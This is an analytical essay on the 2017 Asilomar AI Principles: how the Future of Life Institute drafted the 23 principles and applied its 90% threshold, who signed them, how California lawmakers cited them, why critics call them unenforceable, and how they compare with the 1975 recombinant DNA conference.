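# The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017: how they were written, who signed them, and whether they could bind anyone

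## How the 23 principles were drafted and what they say

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements about how people ought to research, build and govern artificial intelligence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, published them in January 2017 after a conference it held that month at the Asilomar conference grounds in Pacific Grove, California. The principles are named after the venue, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA. They cover research funding, privacy, weapons and the possibility of machines more capable than any human. Anyone could sign them, and signing created no legal duty. Gizmodo, a technology news site, pointed out in an early report that FLI had made no provision for enforcing or updating the list.

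### The institute and its second conference

FLI was less than three years old at the time. According to *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Meia Chita-Tegmark worked out the idea for it in January 2014 and brought in the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Viktoriya Krakovna, then a graduate student at Harvard. Tallinn offered up to $100,000 a year. The founders spent much of that first year preparing a conference in Puerto Rico, which took place in January 2015. They wanted AI researchers to stop arguing about how worried to be and agree on safety research that could start right away. Elon Musk announced a donation there, which came to $10 million. The money paid for 37 research projects, according to *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (Bartosch, Bauberger et al., 2018), a critique from the Federation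 of German Scientists.

FLI had tried out its drafting method at the Puerto Rico meeting. Before that meeting, volunteers gathered research ideas, asked people in the field for comments and condensed the results into a document on research priorities. The attendees then improved the document, and almost all of them signed an open letter endorsing the research. FLI used much the same method at Asilomar, but the problem was harder because people can agree that a topic deserves study without agreeing on what to do about it.

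*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) gives the conference programme. A workshop for FLI's grant recipients preceded the conference, which ran from the evening of Thursday 5 January to midday on Sunday 8 January. Friday was mostly about economics and jobs. Saturday covered human-level AI in the morning and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) in the afternoon, and Sunday covered law, policy and ethics. On Friday and Saturday there were two hours of breakout sessions after lunch. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Yann LeCun of Facebook gave talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI sat on the panel on law, and Dario Amodei, then also at OpenAI, sat on one about technical research. The seven-member scientific organising committee included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Peter Norvig of Google and Francesca Rossi of IBM and the University of Padova. Musk and Tallinn were among the sponsors.

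About 160 people attended, including FLI's own staff and volunteers. Conn's page has a caption to the group photograph and a list of those missing from it, which together account for 157 people, one of them unidentified. Tegmark's version of the list adds two speakers, Hassabis and the computer scientist Rao Kambhampati. FLI gives the attendance as more than 100, but two other sources give figures that are far too high. Bartosch and colleagues report "almost 1000 participants", and Blue and Hogan (2024) report "over 1000" in *Getting democracy wrong*, a critical article that compares the meeting with the Asilomar conferences on biotechnology. The error may have come from the signatures, since Bartosch and colleagues also report that more than 1,000 scientists signed within six weeks. Blue and Hogan cite what seems to be the same German paper, listed under another of its authors, and may have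 taken the number from it.

Support from 90% of a thousand people is much broader than support from 90% of 160, and FLI had chosen the 160, since attendance was by invitation only. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) complained that he had been a guest in Puerto Rico but was not invited to Asilomar, where he would have argued for a stronger principle on transparency.

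### From the long list to the final survey

Nearly everything known about the drafting comes from the organisers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they began while planning the meeting, by reading existing reports on the benefits and dangers of AI and compiling a long list of views on how society should manage the technology. They then looked for overlaps and ways to simplify, and reduced the list to a first set of principles. They surveyed the invitees, who suggested changes and additional principles, and used the replies to produce what they call a "significantly revised list", the version attendees had at Asilomar.

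Two further rounds followed at the conference. In the first, small breakout groups commented on the list in detail and proposed several new principles, better wordings for existing ones and, in several cases, two or more competing versions of the same principle. In the second, FLI surveyed all the attendees to find out how much support each version had. Each of the 23 principles on the final list had the support of at least 90% of participants.

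Principle 2, on research funding, suggests that a good deal of the organisers' own material survived this process. It includes four sample questions for researchers, three of which closely follow questions that FLI had printed as session headings in the conference programme. These three concern how to make AI systems robust against malfunction and hacking, how to automate without depriving people of income or purpose, and how to update legal systems. Attendees may well have liked the questions, but they were approving language that the hosts had probably written beforehand.

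FLI has since rewritten its account of the process. The current page is still dated 18 January 2017, but it calls the principles among the most influential of their kind, a judgement nobody could have made in the week they were released. Part of the original account survives in *Die „Asilomar AI Principles“ zu Künstlicher Intelligenz*, a 2018 German article by Rehbein, which quotes the organisers as saying that the consensus among attendees "allowed us to set a high bar for inclusion" and that "we only retained principles if at least 90% of the attendees agreed".

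Both versions give the figure of 90%, but they use it differently. In the present text it is the level of support that each principle turned out to have, while in the original it is a rule for deciding which principles stayed in. The organisers seem to say in the original that they could set so strict a rule because they had already seen how much agreement there was. If that reading is right, they fixed the threshold late, perhaps with the survey results in hand. The agreement would still be real, but 90% would not be a test that FLI had announced in advance and the principles then passed.

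It is also unclear what the 90% is a percentage of. Taken literally, the original sentence requires 142 of the 157 people on Conn's page to have answered the survey and agreed, so 16 people could have kept a principle off the list by disagreeing or not answering. That would be a remarkably high response rate, so FLI more likely counted only those who replied. If half of the attendees replied, eight objectors could have kept a principle off the list.

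The Future of Life Institute (FLI) appears never to have published the figures that would settle this. Its account gives no vote counts or response rate. It also doesn't list the principles that failed or the rival wordings that lost, or explain what happened when two versions of one principle both passed 90%. FLI's online follow-up material consists of essays on individual principles and interviews with researchers. These show what particular people thought, but not where the attendees disagreed or which stronger proposals they rejected.

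### What participants made of it

The conference also had a confidentiality rule, which Conn calls a "FrieNDA", a non-disclosure agreement among friends. FLI posted talks only with the speaker's approval and discouraged attendees from reporting who had said what. As a result, there are few first-hand descriptions of the drafting, and they are rather general.

The liveliest account is the blogger Scott Alexander's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*, published on Slate Star Codex the month after the conference. He described a lunch session where attendees were to discuss the draft principles, possibly reword them, and decide which ones they supported. He thought most of the drafts were "generic platitudes" and found it very funny to watch so many brilliant people argue over them. Reactions varied widely between tables, with some people rolling their eyes at the project and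 others becoming emotionally invested in it. At Alexander's table, the moderator, a Harvard philosophy professor, explained the moral reasoning behind each proposal and led the group to what seemed, in hindsight, the obviously correct answer. His girlfriend told him that people at other tables nearly came to blows.

This is one man's comic account, and most of what he says about the other tables is second-hand. But Gizmodo separately reported that the discussions were often contentious, and FLI describes groups producing competing versions of the same sentence, so the disagreement was probably real. Alexander's account also suggests that much depended on who was running the table. He thought the conference did a great job of making everyone aware that everyone else considered alignment research (research on giving AI systems the goals people intend) valuable, in a way "not entirely constrained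 by whether any such agreement actually existed".

Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, viewed the exercise more favorably. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), he explained that he had signed because he saw FLI's list as "something like a meta-analysis" that gathered existing proposals and kept the best, rather than just one more set of principles. The White House, the engineers' association IEEE and a standing committee at Stanford had all recently produced similar documents.

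Lin's and Alexander's views are closer than they sound. A method that starts with what earlier documents have in common, then drops whatever more than a tenth of a mixed audience dislikes, is likely to produce sentences most readers have seen before. Lin wanted that kind of consolidation, while Alexander, at the lunch table, thought it sounded like platitudes.

People who signed the principles did not always mean the same thing by signing. Under Principle 19, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told FLI that as a scientist he of course agreed, but that the principle bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was far more worried about lost jobs and terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville supported the principle for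 nearly the opposite reason. He thought safety researchers should assume that AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that.

### The text

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) divides the 23 principles into three groups. Principles 1 to 5, "Research Issues", cover the aim and funding of AI research, contact with policy-makers, openness among researchers, and competition. Principles 6 to 18, "Ethics and Values", form the largest group. They call for safe systems, explanations when AI causes harm or plays a part in a court's decision, AI goals that match human values, privacy, widely shared benefits, and human control over what people delegate to machines. Principles 19 to 23, "Longer-term Issues", concern AI much more powerful than anything that existed in 2017. A two-sentence preamble assumes that development will continue and says it will offer "amazing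 opportunities" if the principles guide it.

Most of the later argument about the principles is about six of them. The table gives their content, with the original words in quotation marks.

| Principle | Wording | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| 5, Race Avoidance | Teams that develop AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". | should |
| 13, Liberty and Privacy | AI applied to personal data "must not unreasonably curtail people's real or perceived liberty". | must |
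| 18, AI Arms Race | "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." | should |
| 21, Risks | AI risks, above all catastrophic or existential ones, "must be subject to planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact". | must |
| 22, Recursive Self-Improvement | Systems designed to improve or copy themselves, where this could make them rapidly better or more numerous, "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". | must |
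| 23, Common Good | The development of superintelligence should serve only "widely shared ethical ideals" and the good of all humanity "rather than one state or organization". | should |

Only Principles 13, 21 and 22 contain the word "must". Nineteen of the others contain "should". Principle 9 contains neither word and describes the designers and builders of advanced AI as "stakeholders" in the moral consequences of its use, with a responsibility and an opportunity to shape them. Principles 21 and 22 are in the long-term group, so some of the firmest language on the list applies to dangers that were still hypothetical in 2017.

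Each "must" also comes with an adverb or adjective that someone would have to interpret. Principle 13 rules out only unreasonable restrictions of liberty, and Principle 22 requires "strict" measures without naming any. None of the three "must" principles identifies who has to act. Principle 5 does identify a group, teams developing AI systems, but it uses "should" instead of "must".

Principles 5 and 18 have similar titles but different subjects. Principle 18 is about states competing to build weapons that select and kill people without a human decision. Principle 5 is about developers of any kind of AI who might skimp on safety to finish first. Under it, developers should cooperate enough that competition doesn't erode their safety standards, but they needn't slow down or stop competing. Lin agreed with the aim but doubted that developers could cooperate this way, because he thought it required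 a shared professional culture, which AI lacked. He argued that AI practitioners came from several fields and, unlike lawyers or architects, had no common training or licence.

Lin's worry about Principle 21 was more technical. "Expected impact" suggests multiplying the harm an event would do by its probability, and Lin's point was that this formula fails when the numbers are very large. He imagined a catastrophe that would affect everyone on Earth and has a probability of 0.000001%, or one in a hundred million. If it killed all of the roughly 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, the formula gives 75 expected deaths, a manageable number. But if one also counts all the people who would then never be born, the harm has no obvious upper limit, and the same tiny probability could justify almost any expense. Lin wanted to know whether "commensurate" meant in proportion to the probability, the damage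 or their product, because each could lead to a different policy.

Principle 22 concerns AI systems that improve AI systems, so that each generation speeds up the next. It applies to systems "designed to" do this or to copy themselves. A program that rewrites its own code and tests the result would clearly fall under it. An ordinary coding assistant that makes AI researchers faster might not, although it could speed up progress by a similar amount.

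Lin thought Principle 23 was perhaps the most ambitious of all, and he was glad to have it on paper. He said the hard part would be working out which ethical values people share, and that if there was no common set, someone would have to decide whose values to follow.

FLI knew that much of the wording was loose, and at least one of its founders, Aguirre, thought this an advantage. When Gizmodo asked him about Principle 1, which says that research should aim at "beneficial intelligence", he said he hoped people would interpret it in many ways. At that early stage, he wanted developers to think about the consequences of their tools at all, instead of only making them stronger and faster. A drafter who expects others to work out the details can reasonably write this way, but the text alone will rarely show whether someone has broken a principle.

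### The date of release

FLI's page for the principles is now dated 11 August 2017, and some later reproductions repeat that date. The principles were public almost seven months earlier. Rehbein cites FLI's original post about the drafting, whose web address contains the date 17 January 2017. On 31 January, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk announced in *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) that people were already signing them. Hibbard criticised the "recently published" principles on 1 February, and a day later the *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) invited readers to add their names. The August date probably reflects a later change to the website.

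Bartosch and colleagues say the conference adopted the principles on 6 January. That is hard to reconcile with the programme, which had a second round of breakout sessions on 7 January, and FLI held its final survey only after the groups had finished. FLI has rewritten its account of how the principles were drafted, but their wording seems unchanged since the release. Principles 5, 13 and 18, as Rehbein quoted them in 2018, match the text on FLI's page today word for word.

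## Who signed, and the case that the principles had influence

Signatures came in quickly at first. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reported more than 1,500 by 31 January 2017, and the total reached 2,515 by 3 February. The Future of Life Institute's page now gives a total of 5,720, so about 44% of the signatures arrived within four weeks of the conference. The same page also has an older count of 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others. That count probably dates from around March 2018, because a California resolution gives a figure of "more than 1,200" researchers for that month.

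The figure of 5,720 dates from June 2023 or earlier. *ACR 96* (2023), a record of a later California resolution kept by the news organisation CalMatters, includes a text from that month that gives 1,797 researchers and 3,923 others, which adds up to 5,720. It seems more likely that FLI has stopped updating the number than that nobody has signed since, because an open form on a well-known page would normally gain at least a few names in three years.

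Fewer than a third of the signers are AI or robotics researchers, and politicians have described both the researchers and the other signers more generously than the Future of Life Institute (FLI) does. FLI lists them as "AI/Robotics Researchers" and "Other Endorsers". The 2023 resolution called the others "leaders in government, industry, and academia", and the legislature's staff called the researchers "the world's leading AI researchers". Some of them certainly were, but anyone could sign. FLI checks signatures on its open letters with email verification, spam and duplicate filters, and a staff review, which help catch fake names but don't measure anyone's standing in the field.

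The table lists eight of the famous people who signed the principles, with the posts they held when the principles came out. The last column shows whether each is on the short list of prominent signatories in the Future of Life Institute's 2018 announcement, *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles*.

| Signatory | Post in early 2017 | Named by FLI in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, co-chair of OpenAI | Yes |
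| Stephen Hawking | Physicist at Cambridge | Yes |
| Demis Hassabis | Co-founder and chief executive of DeepMind | Yes |
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor at the University of Montreal, head of its machine learning institute | Yes |
| Stuart Russell | Professor of computer science at Berkeley | Yes |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and research director of OpenAI | No |
| Dario Amodei | Researcher at OpenAI | No |
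| Yann LeCun | Director of AI research at Facebook | No |

### What a signature meant

All of these people signed as individuals. In its 2018 announcement, FLI credited the endorsements to "AI research leaders at" Google DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI, and did not claim that any of the companies had endorsed the principles. Kevin Kiley, the California assemblyman who proposed the first resolution, also referred to people when he told Techwire that "the heads of AI at Facebook and Google and Apple are signatories", but a listener could easily think that the three companies had signed.

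A research director such as LeCun could influence what his group worked on, but he couldn't commit Facebook's board or its budget. Musk and Hassabis ran companies and could have tried to make the principles company policy, but signing didn't do that by itself.

Other signers also committed themselves to very little. FLI invites people to "demonstrate your support" by adding a name. Signers don't promise to take any particular step, report on their progress or leave an employer that ignores the principles. The page has a contact address for people whose signature appears by mistake, but no procedure for complaints about a signatory who acts against the principles. Signers do give up some deniability. Hassabis and Amodei have publicly supported a sentence about not cutting corners on safety, and critics can quote it back to them, though how much that matters depends on how much they mind.

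### The argument for the principles

Supporters can start with what AI researchers felt free to say in 2017. Scott Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that the conference was in part "a coming-out party for AI safety research". One of the most popular talks was about "breaking the taboo" on the subject. The speaker mentioned a postdoc who had hidden his AI safety work from his professor and later learned that the professor was secretly working on it too.

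Both men already thought the work was worth doing, but they lacked common knowledge, which exists when everybody knows something and also knows that everybody else knows it. Private conversations produce it slowly because each person has to risk going first. A public list that includes Hassabis, LeCun and Bengio can produce it almost at once, and a student can show that list to a sceptical supervisor. This can work even if the signers agree on rather little, which was roughly Alexander's joke about the conference.

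It would be easy to credit the principles with too much here.

Alexander was describing the conference, which he saw as one contribution to a change already under way. FLI's 2015 open letter and research funding had come first, and Alexander heard people at Asilomar talk about the "lucrative grants" they had received. A grant gives a researcher a much better reason to change research topics than signing the principles does. The principles probably helped most with people who hadn't attended, but nobody seems to have measured that effect.

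Supporters can also defend the loose wording. Dan Weld and Roman Yampolskiy, who disagreed about whether superhuman AI deserved urgent attention, could both sign Principle 19. Other comments that the Future of Life Institute collected from signers are similarly varied:

- Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, supported Principle 18 because of the weapons he expected armies to field soon, which would run on what he called "stupid AI".
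- Francesca Rossi of IBM wanted Principle 10, which covers highly autonomous systems, to apply equally where a person makes the final decision.
- Bengio saw Principle 15, on shared prosperity, as a safety measure, because he thought people were more likely to misuse AI in a violent and unequal society.
- Kay Firth-Butterfield, who taught law at the University of Texas, expected AI to change society profoundly even before it was "advanced", the word used in Principle 20.

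Some of these people would not have signed a text that took a position on when superintelligence would arrive. The loose wording allowed researchers worried about current weapons and researchers worried about future machines to sign the same document. That has some value for starting a conversation, but much less for settling what a company may do.

The third argument is that AI develops faster than legislatures and agencies can write rules for it. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, made this argument in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Soft law is his term for principles, codes and similar norms that set expectations but can't be directly enforced by governments. Experts can agree on soft law quickly, revise it when the technology changes and apply it across borders, although they can't make anyone comply. The European Union adopted its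 AI Act only in 2024, seven years after Asilomar.

On this view, soft law can also make later legislation easier. Experts settle on a vocabulary, politicians endorse it because they lose nothing by doing so, and supporters of a binding bill can later cite that endorsement. This is plausible, and California is a good place to check it.

### California's resolutions

Kiley introduced Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215 on 5 April 2018. According to Open States' *ACR 215* (2018), the Assembly passed it on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August, and the Secretary of State chaptered it on 7 September. A concurrent resolution only records the opinion of the two houses, though FLI made it sound like a law by announcing that the state had "unanimously adopted legislation". The official text, California Legislature's *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), reproduces all 23 principles, expresses support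 for them as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy, and directs the chief clerk to send copies to Kiley. The resolution creates no duty for developers or state agencies. FLI acknowledged in its announcement that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

Kiley and FLI also had somewhat different hopes for the resolution. Kiley said it would help reinforce "California's competitive edge" in AI, while Jessica Cussins, who led FLI's AI policy work, wanted norms to "counteract dangerous race dynamics". The two aims are compatible under Principle 5, but people could again support the same text for different reasons.

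Five years later, Assemblyman Josh Hoover tried to repeat the endorsement with ACR 96, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described as "virtually identical" to the first resolution. No organisation registered support or opposition. The Assembly adopted it by 74 votes to 0 on 14 August 2023, and the Senate referred it to its Judiciary Committee on 23 August. Open States' *ACR 96* (2023) lists no later action, and CalMatters lists the resolution as "Failed". However, AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists it as enacted on 30 November 2024. That was the last day of the two-year legislative session, when unfinished measures expire, so the date is probably when the resolution expired.

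In August 2023, California lawmakers adopted a resolution backing the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights rather than the Asilomar principles. The California Legislature's *Senate Concurrent Resolution No. 17* (2023), filed on the day ACR 96 reached the Judiciary Committee, also expressed a commitment to "examining and implementing" the Blueprint. There is no sign that lawmakers rejected the Asilomar list, but it was no longer the only set of AI principles they could endorse.

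Two later bills that would bind people are better evidence of influence. SB 1047, introduced in 2024, would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to take precautions against mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks and similar harms. Penalties could reach 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for the legislators voting on the bill, California Senate Judiciary Committee staff opened their discussion of responsible AI frameworks with the Asilomar principles and ACR 215. They called the principles "aspirational rather than prescriptive" and emphasised the part about catastrophic or existential risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

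The second bill, AB 316, which Newsom signed in October 2025, stops defendants from arguing in court that an AI system caused harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) repeats much of the earlier passage and adds that one key admonition from the principles is to "recognize that [AI's] risks are potentially catastrophic or existential". Those words come from the staff's own summary in the 2024 analysis, not from the principles, and they are weaker than Principle 21, which calls for action on such risks.

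Documents therefore connect Asilomar to ACR 215 and to the analysis of a bill that became law, but the connection is weak. Both analyses carry the same staff initials, so the second mention may be little more than reused text. The SB 1047 analysis also shows that other documents had more influence, since lawmakers used them to write the bill but used the Asilomar principles to introduce the subject. The committee built its definition of AI from wording by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and by NIST, the US standards agency. The bill's threshold for computing power was the same as in President Biden's executive order on AI.

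### Other cases and the problem of similar wording

The Future of Life Institute makes the broader claim that people recognise the principles as "formative to many subsequent AI ethics and governance efforts". Several well-known efforts did follow within about two years, but the timing alone doesn't show influence. Better evidence would be a later text that cites the principles, a drafter who remembers using them, or a provision that would otherwise have been different.

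In April 2018 more than 50 AI researchers said they would boycott KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a research centre with the arms manufacturer Hanwha Systems. They called off the boycott within days, after KAIST's president gave assurances that the university wouldn't develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. Walsh, who organised the boycott, had signed the Asilomar principles, and Principle 18 is about this kind of weapon. But he had also helped organise an open letter against autonomous weapons in 2015, so he would probably have acted against KAIST even without the Asilomar conference. The boycott is better evidence that researchers can apply pressure when they have a specific target and demand than that the principles had influence.

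Bengio, who had signed the Asilomar list in 2017, was also one of the leading figures in the Montreal Declaration, a set of ten principles that the University of Montreal published in December 2018. However, the declaration was drafted quite differently, with several hundred people taking part in public workshops, and Bengio's involvement doesn't show where its ideas came from.

OpenAI's founders may have influenced the principles as much as the principles influenced the company's Charter. In the Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building highly capable general AI first, and to help it instead. This resembles Principle 5 but is a much more definite commitment. Several OpenAI researchers had been at Asilomar. But OpenAI had announced in December 2015 that it wanted AI to benefit humanity as a whole, more than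 a year before the Asilomar attendees approved similar language in Principle 23.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena examined 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019). Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. Fjeld, Achten and colleagues sorted the contents of 36 prominent AI principles documents into eight themes in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They found fairness and non-discrimination in all 36, and privacy and accountability in 97% each.

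These counts show that authors around the world came to write about similar topics, but not who copied whom. FLI had itself started from existing reports, so a later text that resembles the Asilomar list may share a source with it. Drafters are also likely to think of privacy and safety on their own. And although Fjeld and colleagues found the theme of fairness and non-discrimination everywhere, none of the 23 Asilomar principles mentions discrimination or bias.

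Overlap with the Asilomar principles is better evidence of influence when the shared content is unusual. The OECD's principles of May 2019 mostly cover matters that appear in nearly every list. The Beijing AI Principles, which a Chinese research academy and its partners released the same month, also call for avoiding a malicious AI race and for research on the risks of superintelligence. Few lists at the time included either, so Asilomar is a more plausible source for Beijing's text than for the OECD's. Another possible source is Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which discussed both subjects at length.

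## The case that the principles are too vague and too narrowly made to enforce

Even if later documents borrowed from the Asilomar list, that wouldn't make the list enforceable. To hold a developer to a principle, someone would need to know whom it binds, what it requires, what standard applies, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach. The table gives the answers for Principles 5, 13 and 22.

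| Question | 5, Race Avoidance | 13, Liberty and Privacy | 22, Recursive Self-Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | "Teams developing AI systems" | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| What must they do? | Cooperate so that teams don't skimp on safety | Avoid curtailing liberty "unreasonably" when applying AI to personal data | Put certain self-improving or self-copying systems under safety and control measures |
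| By which standard? | "Safety standards", none specified | "Unreasonably", undefined | "Strict", undefined |
| Who checks? | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The last two rows would be much the same for the other 20 principles, although Principle 8 does mention "a competent human authority" that could audit an AI system's explanation in a court case.

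### Three principles in practice

Principle 5 is the only one of the three that names a group, so it is the fairest one to try out. Suppose a company plans eight weeks of safety tests for a new model, then cuts them to two when a competitor announces a release date. The engineers may have wanted all eight weeks, and the principle doesn't mention executives who overrule them. The company can say that nobody offered to cooperate and, perhaps truthfully, that its competitor tests for less than two weeks. To call this corner-cutting, a critic needs a standard that both companies were supposed to meet.

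Bartosch and colleagues objected in 2018 that no such safety standards existed, and Rehbein, who co-wrote that paper, repeated the point in his own article. They expected standards to be hard to find while AI developed so much faster than legislation. Rehbein thought this gap ought to lead to a moratorium, but could hardly imagine one with so much money and power at stake. The objection is slightly overstated, because carmakers and machine builders already had technical standards for safety-critical software. But those standards didn't settle how long to test a general-purpose AI model or which results should stop its release.

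Bartosch and colleagues also argued that employers reward cooperation with outsiders only as far as it serves their own goals. A researcher who put Principle 5 ahead of profit or national security might lose their job or even go to prison.

An enforceable version would not be hard to write. It could require any company training a model above a certain size to run a named set of tests and send the results to an agency 60 days before release, with a fine for failing to do so. But each of those details would have given someone at Asilomar a reason to vote against it.

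Rehbein called the wording of Principle 13 extremely subtle, because it implies that AI may curtail people's liberty as long as it doesn't do so "unreasonably". He offered three German translations of that word, which mean roughly irrational, inappropriate and excessive. He argued that in a democracy only courts may restrict basic freedoms, and only under strict conditions.

A rule with a vague word can still be enforced if someone has the job of interpreting it. The US Constitution prohibits "unreasonable searches and seizures", and judges have spent more than two centuries working out what that covers. Principle 13 uses a similar word, but its drafters gave nobody that job. The problem with Principle 12, on personal privacy, is its scope. It gives people rights over the data "they generate", which, as Bartosch and colleagues pointed out, leaves out data that others collect about them and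 anything an AI system infers by combining records.

Bartosch and colleagues thought the wording of Principle 22 suited its subject. They preferred it to Principle 21, which calls for "efforts" against catastrophic risks, because efforts can be appropriate and still fail. They objected that Principle 22 allows work on highly capable AI to continue and leaves no room for a ban, though they conceded that somebody would probably break a ban to gain an advantage. The word "strict" in Principle 22 is also hard to enforce. A company could review its own self-improving system once a month and call that strict, because the text sets no standard for what counts.

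### The objection to the 90% rule

Rehbein blamed the voting rule for some of the weak wording. If a principle needed 90% support, a little over a tenth of the voters could keep any prohibition off the list. He was therefore not surprised that Principle 18 opposes an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons but not the weapons themselves. He preferred the precautionary principle, the rule in EU law that serious possible harm justifies protective measures before there is proof. As he read it, that rule would require 90% of people to agree before anyone could use such weapons.

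The organisers can reply that they were looking for agreement, not deciding what to permit. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes the aim of the conference as finding the AI community's shared vision, "should it exist". Leaving a ban off the list didn't make any weapon legal, and a sentence in favour of autonomous weapons would also have needed 90% support. Rehbein's explanation is also a guess, since FLI never published the failed proposals and there may have been no vote on a ban.

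He went further and said that the signatories apparently had nothing against these weapons, which is wrong about at least some of them. Stefano Ermon, a Stanford computer scientist whom FLI lists among the signers, commented on Principle 18 that he didn't want his work to help develop weapons at all. FLI had published an open letter on autonomous weapons in 2015 and, as Bartosch and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, presented a film about the dangers at United Nations talks in November 2017. It was still campaigning in September 2026, when it co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials called on states to start negotiating a treaty.

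Rehbein's alternative has the same flaw as the rule he criticises. If 90% must agree before anyone may use a technology, a tenth of the voters can block a cancer-screening program as easily as a weapon. EU law deals more with how much evidence of danger justifies acting, and it doesn't set a voting threshold of this kind.

Part of the objection still holds. Requiring 90% agreement favours principles that hardly anyone minds over prohibitions, which usually bother somebody. This is harmless in a record of what a group agreed on, but it matters more when a legislature adopts the list as "guiding values", as California's did in 2018, because readers cannot tell what a small minority kept out.

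### The 1975 conference and its funding sanction

The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 ended up with rules that had some force, mainly because a government agency paid for most of their research. In 1974 a committee chaired by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, asked scientists to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments. Berg had put off his own work with a monkey virus because several scientists feared that bacteria carrying its DNA might escape and cause cancer in people. The committee also called for an international conference and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up a group to write guidelines.

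The conference met in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could go ahead behind physical and biological barriers. This agreement was voluntary. Fredrickson, who as director of NIH had to decide what should replace it, recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by 1976 the Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists".

On 23 June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines to govern research in its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors, about 25,000 recipients in all (National Institutes of Health, 1976). The guidelines were stricter than the scientists' recommendations at Asilomar. NIH temporarily prohibited some experiments and set containment levels for the others according to the type of DNA. Principle 22 would need similar rules to give "strict safety and control measures" a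 definite meaning.

The verbs in the NIH guidelines were no stronger than those in FLI's principles. Fredrickson emphasised that NIH's were "guidelines, not regulations", and that most of the verbs were "shoulds", with some "shalls" added after a public hearing. The guidelines had more force because NIH could withhold money from a laboratory that ignored them.

That threat didn't reach companies that paid for their own research. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that critics had raised this gap at the NIH hearing. Johnson (1982) explained to Congress in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that other federal agencies adopted the guidelines for research they funded, and that most companies chose to follow them. In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research. Scientists and their organisations lobbied against the bills, and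 none reached the floor of either house. Some local governments acted anyway. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, passed an ordinance in 1977 that Time's *Doomsday* described as only slightly stricter than the NIH guidelines.

In 1981 the biologists Allan Campbell and David Baltimore proposed turning the NIH guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties, rather like the 2017 principles. The proposal had a good chance, because many people by then thought the early fears exaggerated and Baltimore had helped organise the 1975 conference. NIH's advisory committee considered several versions over ten months. In February 1982 it rejected the idea, voting 17 to 3 to keep the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

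Enforcement did make NIH's rules harder to change. The agency had left out a procedure for revising them, and Fredrickson admitted they were "practically frozen" for two and a half years while the science moved on. This supports the argument that soft law adapts faster, although the delay came partly from poor drafting.

FLI could make no comparable threat in 2017. Companies such as Google and Facebook paid for much of the most advanced AI research themselves, so no public funder could have cut off their funding. FLI could have made the principles a condition of its own future grants, but that would have affected a few dozen academic projects and not DeepMind. There is also no sign that the organisers asked a government agency to turn the list into rules, as Berg's committee had done before its conference began.

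Berg doubted that scientists could govern themselves in such a field. In a 2008 essay that Blue and Hogan quote, he urged scientists at publicly funded institutions to work out regulation with the public as early as possible, and warned that once corporate scientists dominated the research, "it will simply be too late". People at a follow-up meeting in 2000, including many of the original organisers, had already decided that the 1975 model was out of date, partly because of commercial conflicts of interest. By Berg's test, it was probably too late for AI before FLI sent out its invitations.

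The two conferences weren't entirely different, though. Cobb (2025) notes in *Money and murder* that company representatives also attended in 1975, along with people from government agencies and 16 journalists.

### Who was in the room

Blue and Hogan think FLI copied the faults of the 1975 meeting and added some of its own. They argue that the public had no say, that people with a financial interest in AI controlled the process, and that FLI used it to promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority.

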